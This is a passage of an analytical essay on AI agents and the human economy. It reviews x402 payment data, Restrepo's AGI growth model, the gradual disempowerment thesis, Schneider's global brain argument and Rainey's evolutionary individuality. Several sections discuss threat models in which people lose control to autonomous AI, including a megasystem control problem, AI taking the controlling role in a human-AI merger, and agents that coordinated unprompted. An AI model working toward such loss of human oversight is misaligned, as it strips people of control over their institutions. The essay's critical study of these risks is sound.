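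Even a genuine x402 payment may come from an ordinary script rather than an AI agent. Hodge (2026) tried to separate the two in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs. He began with $52.7 million in payments on three blockchains since May 2025 and removed self-payments, bulk transfers from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining $25.6 million, roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million (0.6% to 7.5%) seemed to come from agents.

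Hodge's range depends on the debatable assumption that an agent will try several services, so he counts a payer as a possible agent only if the amounts it pays vary. He acknowledges that this would miss an agent that buys the same weather forecast every morning. Even his higher figure is tiny compared with the almost $17 billion that Anthropic took in during one quarter of 2026. Agents also pay through company accounts and payment cards, and those payments don't appear on a public ledger, so nobody knows the total.

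The x402 payments don't look much like a second economy. In Hodge's data, 99.6% of the money was in USDC, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar, so the agents were in effect using human currency. Ling and colleagues found that the payments mostly formed star-shaped networks, each with one operator at the centre of many wallets, rather than a web of agents trading with each other.

An experiment at Anthropic came closer to a real market. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents spent one week in December 2025 buying and selling employees' belongings on their behalf, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* (2026) reports that 69 employees took part, each with a $100 budget, and that the agents haggled in Slack and closed deals without human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The agents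 replaced people only in the bargaining. Employees supplied the goods and chose what they wanted, Anthropic provided the money, and the employees met afterward to exchange the items.

If agents make more of the buying decisions, their biases will affect which sellers get business. Walter Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs tend to prefer offers written by LLMs. They asked models to choose between two products, two papers or two films, one described by a person and the other by an LLM. The models chose the one described by an LLM more often than human judges did, so they probably weren't just responding to better descriptions.

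In the wage example, a bias worth $0.50 to an AI buyer would force the person to charge under $7.60 instead of $8.10. But the models reacted to the text, not to who would do the work, so a person could remove much of the disadvantage by having an LLM rewrite the offer. This would make sellers more dependent on AI without pushing them out of the market.

### Growth without human labour

An economy can stop needing human work without separating from people. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) shows how this could happen under two main assumptions. The first is that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as the knowledge of how to do every economically valuable task with a finite amount of computing power, or "compute". This includes physical tasks, which computers would do by controlling machines. The second is that the supply of compute grows without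 limit.

The amount of any task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q is the compute spent on it, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is 10, ten units of compute do the work of one person. Restrepo also assumes that markets are competitive and that doubling every kind of work doubles output.

He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, which might include hospitality or crafts, can stay the same size without holding back growth.

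Restrepo's central result is that compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Suppose that people grew all the food and compute made everything else. As compute expanded, everything else would become plentiful and food would become more and more expensive, until it was worth using compute to grow food. Ricardo's principle doesn't prevent this because, as Restrepo points out, when one trading partner is large enough, it produces both goods and sets their relative price.

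If all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the amount of compute that could replace all human workers, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. For example, take ten workers, each replaceable by ten units of compute, and let A be $1. H is then 100. With 100 units of compute, output is $200 and half of it goes to wages. With 9,900 units, output is $10,000, and wages are still $100, or 1% of the total.

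Restrepo writes that if half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI world nobody would miss them. In the example, losing half the workers would reduce output by a quarter today and by 0.5% in the AGI world.

If AI also does scientific research, output grows even faster, at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If compute grew by 20% a year and β were 2, output would grow by 30% a year. That is extremely fast, but the growth rate would stay constant instead of rising without limit.

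Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. So even if no business would hire a person at any positive wage, as in the wage example, people could go on hiring each other, with the same coordination costs as today. In that case, a separate human economy would protect people better than a link to the AI one.

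The proof works only if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the workers in the zone also need land and energy, they have to outbid AI companies for both. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still be no lower than before, and that people own the land. But tenants could still be worse off, because the rents go to landowners.

Responding to Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues raise further doubts. Minerals and other materials could limit growth even if labour did not. Compute may not keep growing quickly, because improvements in chips have slowed. And Restrepo's proof compares full automation with none, but today's economy is already partly automated, so today's workers could still lose from further automation.

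The model also depends heavily on AI being able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers what happens if one essential kind of physical work always needs people. Suppose output depends on cognitive work raised to the power 1 − β and physical work raised to the power β, where β is now a number between 0 and 1. Workers then receive a share β of all income, however much compute there is, so they keep 30% if β is 0.3. The exact share comes from the assumed formula, but the difference from zero shows how much could depend on whether robots can do essential physical work, such as climbing telephone poles.

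*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly objects that companies could expand the work of AI agents much faster than people could verify it, and that unverified work may look useful while damaging the economy. People would then remain essential for deciding what they want, checking results and taking responsibility. This seems plausible for today's agents. But Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work, including checking, so the disagreement is about whether that assumption will ever hold.

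Human needs are also implicit in Restrepo's model. Thompson and colleagues point out that his formula for output combines production with consumers' preferences. Output therefore means things that people value, so the model can't represent an economy that grows by making things nobody wants.

### Losing influence while staying connected

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines that possibility. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These institutions also need people's work, spending, consent and attention, which gives them a reason to keep people alive, educated and fairly content. If AI could supply these instead, that reason would weaken, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

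Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the country's income goes to workers. Most people buy coffee with money they earn by working, and other people grow and deliver it to earn money too. If a company replaces a worker with AI, her wages go to the AI's owners instead. She then has less to spend, so other companies have less reason to make what she wants.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive this process. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. In their milder scenario, people get richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more severe one, AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford necessities. People and AI companies would still be buying in the same market, so this could happen in a fully permeable economy.

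Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a lasting belief could be. If AI systems write, select and read most texts, a belief could spread because AI can easily pass it on, even if it harms people.

"Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, is an early example of a pattern that models reproduce easily. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. But people shared the conversations because they found them fascinating, so we can learn little from Sydney about how culture would develop without human attention.

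Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can apply a harsh law gently. A government that raised its money from AI companies and used AI for policing would depend much less on its citizens' cooperation. They compare such a government to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their people.

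Norway is an obvious problem for this comparison because it has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state loses some of the dependence on its people that helped create them. But Norway still taxes its workers and needs them to run its hospitals and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state needed its people for almost nothing.

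These changes could reinforce one another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would make up for lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using one institution to repair another can just shift the burden. We think the payments would still be much better than nothing, especially if people secured a legal right to them while they had the influence to do so.

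### Would people let it happen?

People might notice they were losing influence and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies that profit from replacing workers can spend part of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, and that a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. These pressures would make resistance difficult, but they don't show that resistance would fail. The researchers think people can still intervene, and suggest measures such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions.

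Another objection is that institutions keep each other in check, as when a government regulates a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues answer that institutions can also influence each other in ways that harm people. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes. The warning is fair, although smoking became much less common once governments and public opinion turned against it.

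The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that people were ever in control. In remarks quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he says that one person has almost no power against the rest of society acting together, but that society rarely unites against anyone. He thinks AI systems in different countries are also unlikely to unite against people, and he expects checks and balances to last.

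Mowshowitz replies that the argument doesn't require AI systems to join forces, only that each company or government hands decisions to AI because its competitors are doing so. This answers Cowen's point about collusion, but his point about the lone individual is harder to dismiss, since it shows that a weak person can live safely under the law. That person, however, belongs to a large group with similar interests, whose work society needs. If society stopped needing the whole group's work, the comparison would no longer hold.

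In Mowshowitz's reading, Cowen also seems to assume that people will control AI systems because they own them. Mowshowitz expects many owners to give their systems a goal and stop supervising them, because supervision is slow. The employees in Project Deal let agents bargain without approving each offer, but they were risking a snowboard and $100. It matters much more whether a company's board would do the same with its factories, which would depend partly on who was legally liable when something went wrong.

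Finally, people might lose influence without becoming worse off. The English aristocracy lost much of its power in the Industrial Revolution, but many aristocrats still lived comfortably, and almost everybody else gained. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history, from an essay by Beren Millidge, as a warning that owning most of the wealth at the start of rapid growth doesn't preserve a group's power. Both readings fit the facts, but the hopeful one depends on the newly powerful respecting the old owners' property. The industrialists had good reason to do so because they relied on the same courts to protect their own.

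Kulveit and colleagues concede that human participation is hard to study because no society has ever gone without it. They want researchers to track AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Trade figures alone would be a poor guide because they don't show who made the decisions. If a family's AI assistant chose its food, insurance and holidays from other companies' agents, the statistics would still record the purchases as household spending, even if nobody in the family had chosen any of them.

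## Are people and AI becoming parts of a larger whole?

In the boldest version of the one-system picture, the network that links people and AI is becoming an entity in its own right. On this view, people and AI are like the cells in a hand, which are parts of something that eats, moves and has children. This claim goes beyond mutual influence, since two people can trade for years and affect each other a great deal without becoming parts of one thing.

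### From the World Brain to the global brain

The comparison between society and a living body is older than computers. Herbert Spencer, a 19th-century sociologist, described society as an organism and thought about what it would need for a nervous system. H. G. Wells's *World Brain* (1938) proposed something more modest, a world encyclopedia that a global institution would keep up to date, with full copies in places as far apart as Peru and Iceland. Despite its name, it would be only a shared memory that people consulted before making their own decisions.

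Later writers thought of the whole as alive. Peter Russell introduced the phrase "global brain" in 1982. Gregory Stock's *Metaman* (1993) described human society and its machines as a "superorganism", a word entomologists had used for ant colonies. In 1996, Francis Heylighen and Johan Bollen gave the global brain idea a more technical form, proposing algorithms to make the web collectively intelligent. They compared web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses.

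Schneider considers this older tradition too utopian because its proponents didn't foresee misaligned AI or the harms of social media. Her claim is narrower in some ways, since she doesn't think the whole internet is one mind and allows that there could be several global brains, perhaps each built around one company's services. She also sets out her reasoning as numbered premises, which makes it easier to test than the older arguments.

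### Schneider's argument

Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with a large and integrated presence on the internet.
3. People become two-way nodes in a global brain by connecting to it.
4. If all this happens, those people become part of a global brain.

The term "hyperintelligent" would cover AI that surpassed people at everything, but it also covers today's LLMs, because they can handle many subjects and already far surpass people at some tasks. Schneider therefore considers the first premise true.

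The second premise depends on what a global brain is. Schneider defines it as a hyperintelligent artificial system with five features. It is a complex adaptive system, it draws on a large amount of internet content, and it has many of the human brain's capacities, such as attention, memory and face recognition. It also includes nodes, such as data centres, sensors and human users. Finally, either it pursues its own goals or an organisation controls it.

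A complex adaptive system consists of connected elements that learn and adjust. Its overall behaviour can be surprising, its elements share at least some of the control, and it responds to changes inside and outside itself. It can also organise itself without being prompted from outside. A town's food shops are an example. When the only bakery closes, the grocer starts to stock bread and the café bakes its own, without anyone planning it.

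Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it sets its own goals and acts on them without constant human oversight. For instance, she imagines that the services of Google's parent company could grow into an "Alphabet Global Brain", which by her definition would be leashed if the company controlled it. A leashed global brain isn't necessarily safe, because a government could use one to watch everyone. It could also become autonomous over time, or contain autonomous parts.

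In the third premise, a node is anything concrete that supplies information to the network or computes something for it. A humidity sensor is a one-way node, or "u-node", because it sends readings but receives nothing back. A two-way node, or "d-node", gives and receives feedback. Someone who lingers over an angry post on social media is a d-node, because the platform responds by showing her more angry posts, and she reacts to those too. Brain implants could make the connection closer, but Schneider thinks a phone is enough.

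She thinks the third premise is also true. She is unsure whether the second is true yet, but expects it to become true within five to ten years. She finished the paper in January 2025, so that means between 2030 and 2035.

These verdicts aren't entirely consistent. The third premise, that people are nodes in a global brain, depends on the second, because a global brain must exist for people to be nodes in it. Schneider's evidence about social media supports a weaker claim, that people are in two-way exchange with existing AI services, which requires only the human-AI feedback loop.

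She expects the second premise to come true mainly for commercial reasons. She reports that Google handles about 92% of searches. Its search, email, maps and documents share data and AI models. A worker whose colleagues edit everything in Google Docs can hardly refuse to use it. Companies profit from linking their services, and governments have similar reasons to combine cameras, phone records and other sources of information.

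These are good reasons to expect more integration, but products can share a login and a database and still be far less integrated than the regions of a brain. Schneider doesn't measure integration, though she suggests researchers could use measures from integrated information theory, which tries to quantify how much a system's parts work as a whole. Until someone measures this integration, we can't tell how close Google's services are to meeting her definition.

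### A part, or only a user?

Schneider counts people who give and receive feedback as parts of a global brain because her definition includes human users, and she offers no separate argument for this. A newspaper reader who writes letters to the editor also gives and receives feedback, but we wouldn't call her a part of the newspaper. Schneider is free to define "global brain" this way, but "part" then means little more than a regular user of a certain kind of network.

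Schneider does answer a related objection. Some philosophers think a notebook or laptop can literally be part of its owner's mind, while critics reply that such devices aren't integrated closely enough with the brain. She tends to side with the critics about laptops, though not about some possible brain implants. She says the dispute doesn't affect her argument, because someone can be part of the network without the network being part of their mind.

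Her paper also provides the basis for a stricter test. When elements combine into a larger whole, they tend to lose some of the freedom they had alone, an effect called "dissolvence". A skin cell, for example, can't survive on its own outside the body. If people were becoming parts in this sense, we would expect them to find it harder and harder to leave the network or act against it.

The worker who can't avoid Google Docs has lost a little freedom of this kind. But many people use rival companies' services and can drop one. Schneider accepts that a person could be a node in several global brains at once, whereas a skin cell belongs to one body. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that culture has not yet turned human groups into separate super-organisms, because people move freely between overlapping groups.

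Markets and languages also involve two-way exchange. A shopper responds to prices and slightly changes them by buying, and a speaker learns words from other people and passes them on. Schneider uses economies as examples of complex adaptive systems. The table applies her full definition to these cases, and the ratings are our own.

| Feature of a global brain | Stock market | English language | Google's linked services |
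|---|---|---|---|
| Complex adaptive system | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Draws on much of the internet | Yes, through traders and their programs | Only through its speakers | Yes |
| Many of the brain's capacities | Mostly only in its traders | Only in its speakers | Several, in its AI models |
| Includes people in two-way exchange | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has its own goals or an organisation in control | No, though an exchange sets trading rules | No | Yes, a company |

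Schneider's definition can exclude markets and languages only because of what the technology can do and who controls it. Two-way exchange with people is supposed to make them parts of a larger whole, but it doesn't distinguish a global brain from a language such as English.

It is harder to say what observation would count against the argument. Schneider warns that a global brain could have hidden capacities, and that governments may run secret "shadow megasystems" that draw on public ones. A single app can also supply data to several networks, so even specialists may not be able to tell where one network ends. She compares us to an ant that has no idea of the colony. All of this may be true, but then failing to find a global brain could never show that there isn't one.

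Her forecast could still be tested if researchers chose a criterion in advance. A company could, for example, stop its search, email and map services from sharing data for a random group of users. If each service still worked almost as well, the services would be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, more like a bundle of products than a brain. If the same were true of every large company's services in 2035, we would have good reason to reject the second premise, at least for public systems.

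### Combinations of services that nobody oversees

Schneider's most practical worry applies whether or not people are parts of a larger whole. She and Kyle Kilian describe a "megasystem control problem", in which the danger comes from many AI services interacting. Rival organisations design these services, so their safety measures may not work together, and the combination may behave in ways none of the designers expected. The traditional control problem, by contrast, concerns a single AI system that becomes too clever for people to control.

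Companies usually test their own chatbots, release them cautiously and correct problems as users report them. Schneider compares this to studying one bird to explain a flock. No company or government has authority over all the services that interact on the internet, and rivals may be unwilling to tell each other how theirs work.

Her evidence that such combinations could become dangerous is fairly thin. She cites a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which OpenAI's AI players learned to gather objects and use them against the other team. The game shows that competing programs can find strategies nobody designed. But the players had a fixed aim in a small artificial world, so we can't infer that commercial services would merge into a system with aims of its own.

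The traffic jam in Leonia and the flash crash of 2010 are better evidence, but of a more ordinary problem, in which programs from several organisations together produce a result that nobody wanted or was in a position to prevent. Neither event had a goal or a single organisation behind it, so neither would count as the work of a global brain under Schneider's definition. A megasystem could therefore do serious damage without becoming the kind of entity her main argument describes.

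### What biology requires of an individual

Biologists have a stricter account of how separate things become one. In a PNAS article, the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that natural selection would act on the two together. Bownds (2025) reprints the article's opening in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) calls the idea speculative but lists some early signs, such as AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partner.

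Natural selection can act on a group as a unit only if groups differ, produce new groups, and pass on their features to them. Some of the differences must also affect how many new groups each group produces. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives honeybee colonies as an example. Colonies vary and start new colonies, and a new colony resembles its parent because both come from the same line of queens. A colony is therefore an evolutionary individual, even though each bee is one too.

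The complex cells that make up animals and plants began with two separate microbes. According to *Mitochondria and Epigenetic Regulation*, one took in the other about two billion years ago and did not digest it. The captured bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. Over time, many of its genes disappeared or moved to the host's genome. In people, its remaining DNA codes for only 13 proteins. The partners now reproduce together, and neither can return to its old way of life.

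Biologists still disagree about the order of these events. *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* finds that many of the genetic changes behind complex cells occurred in the host's lineage before the bacterium arrived. If so, the merger may explain less of the later complexity than popular accounts suggest.

Partners can begin to merge without being suited to each other. In an experiment that Rainey describes, researchers put red and green bacteria of the same strain into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, they kept 30 of these communities and used each one to start two new ones. The green bacteria grew faster and eventually took over when the researchers chose the 30 at random, but the mix survived through 35 rounds when they chose the communities with the most even mix of colours.

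The bacteria had no built-in tendency to stay balanced. The researchers' rule made each community compete as a unit, an effect Rainey calls scaffolding. He expects that continued selection would favour bacteria that kept the balance by themselves, eventually making the rule unnecessary. He thinks society could provide a similar scaffold for people and AI. Suppose every child had to carry an AI device with a copy of the algorithms from their parents' devices. If some pairings of person and AI then led to more children than others, selection could act on the pairings.

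In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey explains why people and today's AI don't form a new evolutionary individual. Tools and language have changed human evolution, but they haven't formed such individuals with the people who use them. An LLM that a company keeps retraining can change the conditions people live in, but pairs of person and AI don't produce offspring pairs that selection could act on. That could change if AI systems reproduced and varied by themselves and became reliably tied to people, or if children inherited AI from their parents.

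Inheritance seems difficult to arrange while AI changes as fast as it does now. If each yearly update preserved 90% of what distinguishes one family's AI from another's, only about 7% would be left after 25 years, or about one human generation. A child's AI would then hardly resemble the one the parent had at the same age. Families might preserve more by passing on personal data instead of the model, but the developer would still control how a new model used the data.

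Rainey's example of businesses is more plausible on a short timescale. Businesses vary and compete, but they don't normally produce offspring that resemble them. If an AI system stored a company's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, someone could copy the system into a new company and hire people to work with it. Markets might then select the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves best. Restaurant chains already do something like this with manuals and training, so the question is whether AI would make the copies much more faithful or the staff much more dependent.

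Rainey warns that if a new individual did form, people might not be in charge of it. They could supply energy and reproduction, like the mitochondria, while AI handled information and control. The partners that formed the complex cell did end up very unequal, but the host supplied the control centre and the newcomer became subordinate. People would be the hosts in this comparison. Rainey's argument doesn't depend on the roles matching, however, because his point is that selection doesn't favour whichever partner started the relationship.

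This proposal is easier to test than Schneider's because it specifies what to look for. We could count how often combinations of people and AI reproduce, measure how closely the copies resemble the originals, and test whether the inherited features affect how many copies a combination leaves. Nobody has yet shown that such a lineage exists.

The two proposals are also largely independent. Schneider says a global brain would develop through market forces, computing costs and regulation, which she does not consider a Darwinian process. A single planet-wide network would have no rivals, so there could be no selection between networks. Conversely, a combination of people and AI could evolve as a unit without thinking as one. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, therefore asks what further organisation such a combination would need to count as a single cognitive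 individual.

### A technology like markets and bureaucracies

A third view treats AI as part of society without proposing any new entity. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, and some also condense it into a form people can act on.

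When frost destroys a bean harvest, the price of beans rises, and a cook hundreds of miles away buys lentils without hearing about the frost. The price gives her enough information to adjust, but leaves out nearly all the detail. Government statistics simplify a population in a similar way. Large models do the same with text and images, and can also rearrange what they have condensed. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

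The gardener in our first example would be doing the same when she asks what to plant. She benefits from what other gardeners have written, and her own post may help someone later. This is a two-way exchange within society, much like the one between shoppers through prices, and people can take part in either without being parts of a brain.

Farrell and colleagues also suggest that people might see an agent where there is none because large, impersonal systems are hard to think about. We turn them into characters, saying that a market is nervous or that a state wants something. Chatbots make this especially easy because they reply in the first person. In *AI as social technology*, Farrell and Shalizi argue that people have long made the same mistake about bureaucracies and nations, which can greatly affect people's lives without having intentions.

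The weak point is their claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents. Developers have since built models into agents that, unlike markets and library catalogues, work for hours and choose many of their own steps. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 also coordinated without being asked. And some of what AI produces is not a rearrangement of human culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, which estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. The move came from games the program had played against itself.

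AlphaGo was not a large language model, so it doesn't directly refute Farrell and colleagues. But developers now train LLMs partly by trial and error, with automated checks on their programs and proofs, so "a summary of human writing" describes LLMs less completely than it once did. Farrell and colleagues accept that some future AI may be more like an agent. Such AI would weaken their comparison with markets, but it wouldn't create a global brain. Society already contains many agents, and AI agents could join it as something more like employees or companies.

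*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) takes a view of this kind, describing a society with new kinds of members. It argues that intelligence grows through people working with AI and through groups of agents that divide and cooperate, and it treats the rules and institutions around them as the main problem.

We find this version of the social view more convincing than the global brain for now, because it explains the same exchanges between people and AI with fewer assumptions. Schneider's worry about oversight still applies, since poor oversight of a system can be dangerous whether or not the system is a mind. Farrell and colleagues point out that before 2008, central banks judged the economy by a few simple measures and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building.

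People inside and outside publishing and finance worked for a long time to establish safeguards such as editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and securities regulators for financial markets. A regulator could likewise require AI companies to disclose which other services theirs exchange data with, and to test the connected services together before release. The regulator could do this without first deciding whether the combined services are a brain.
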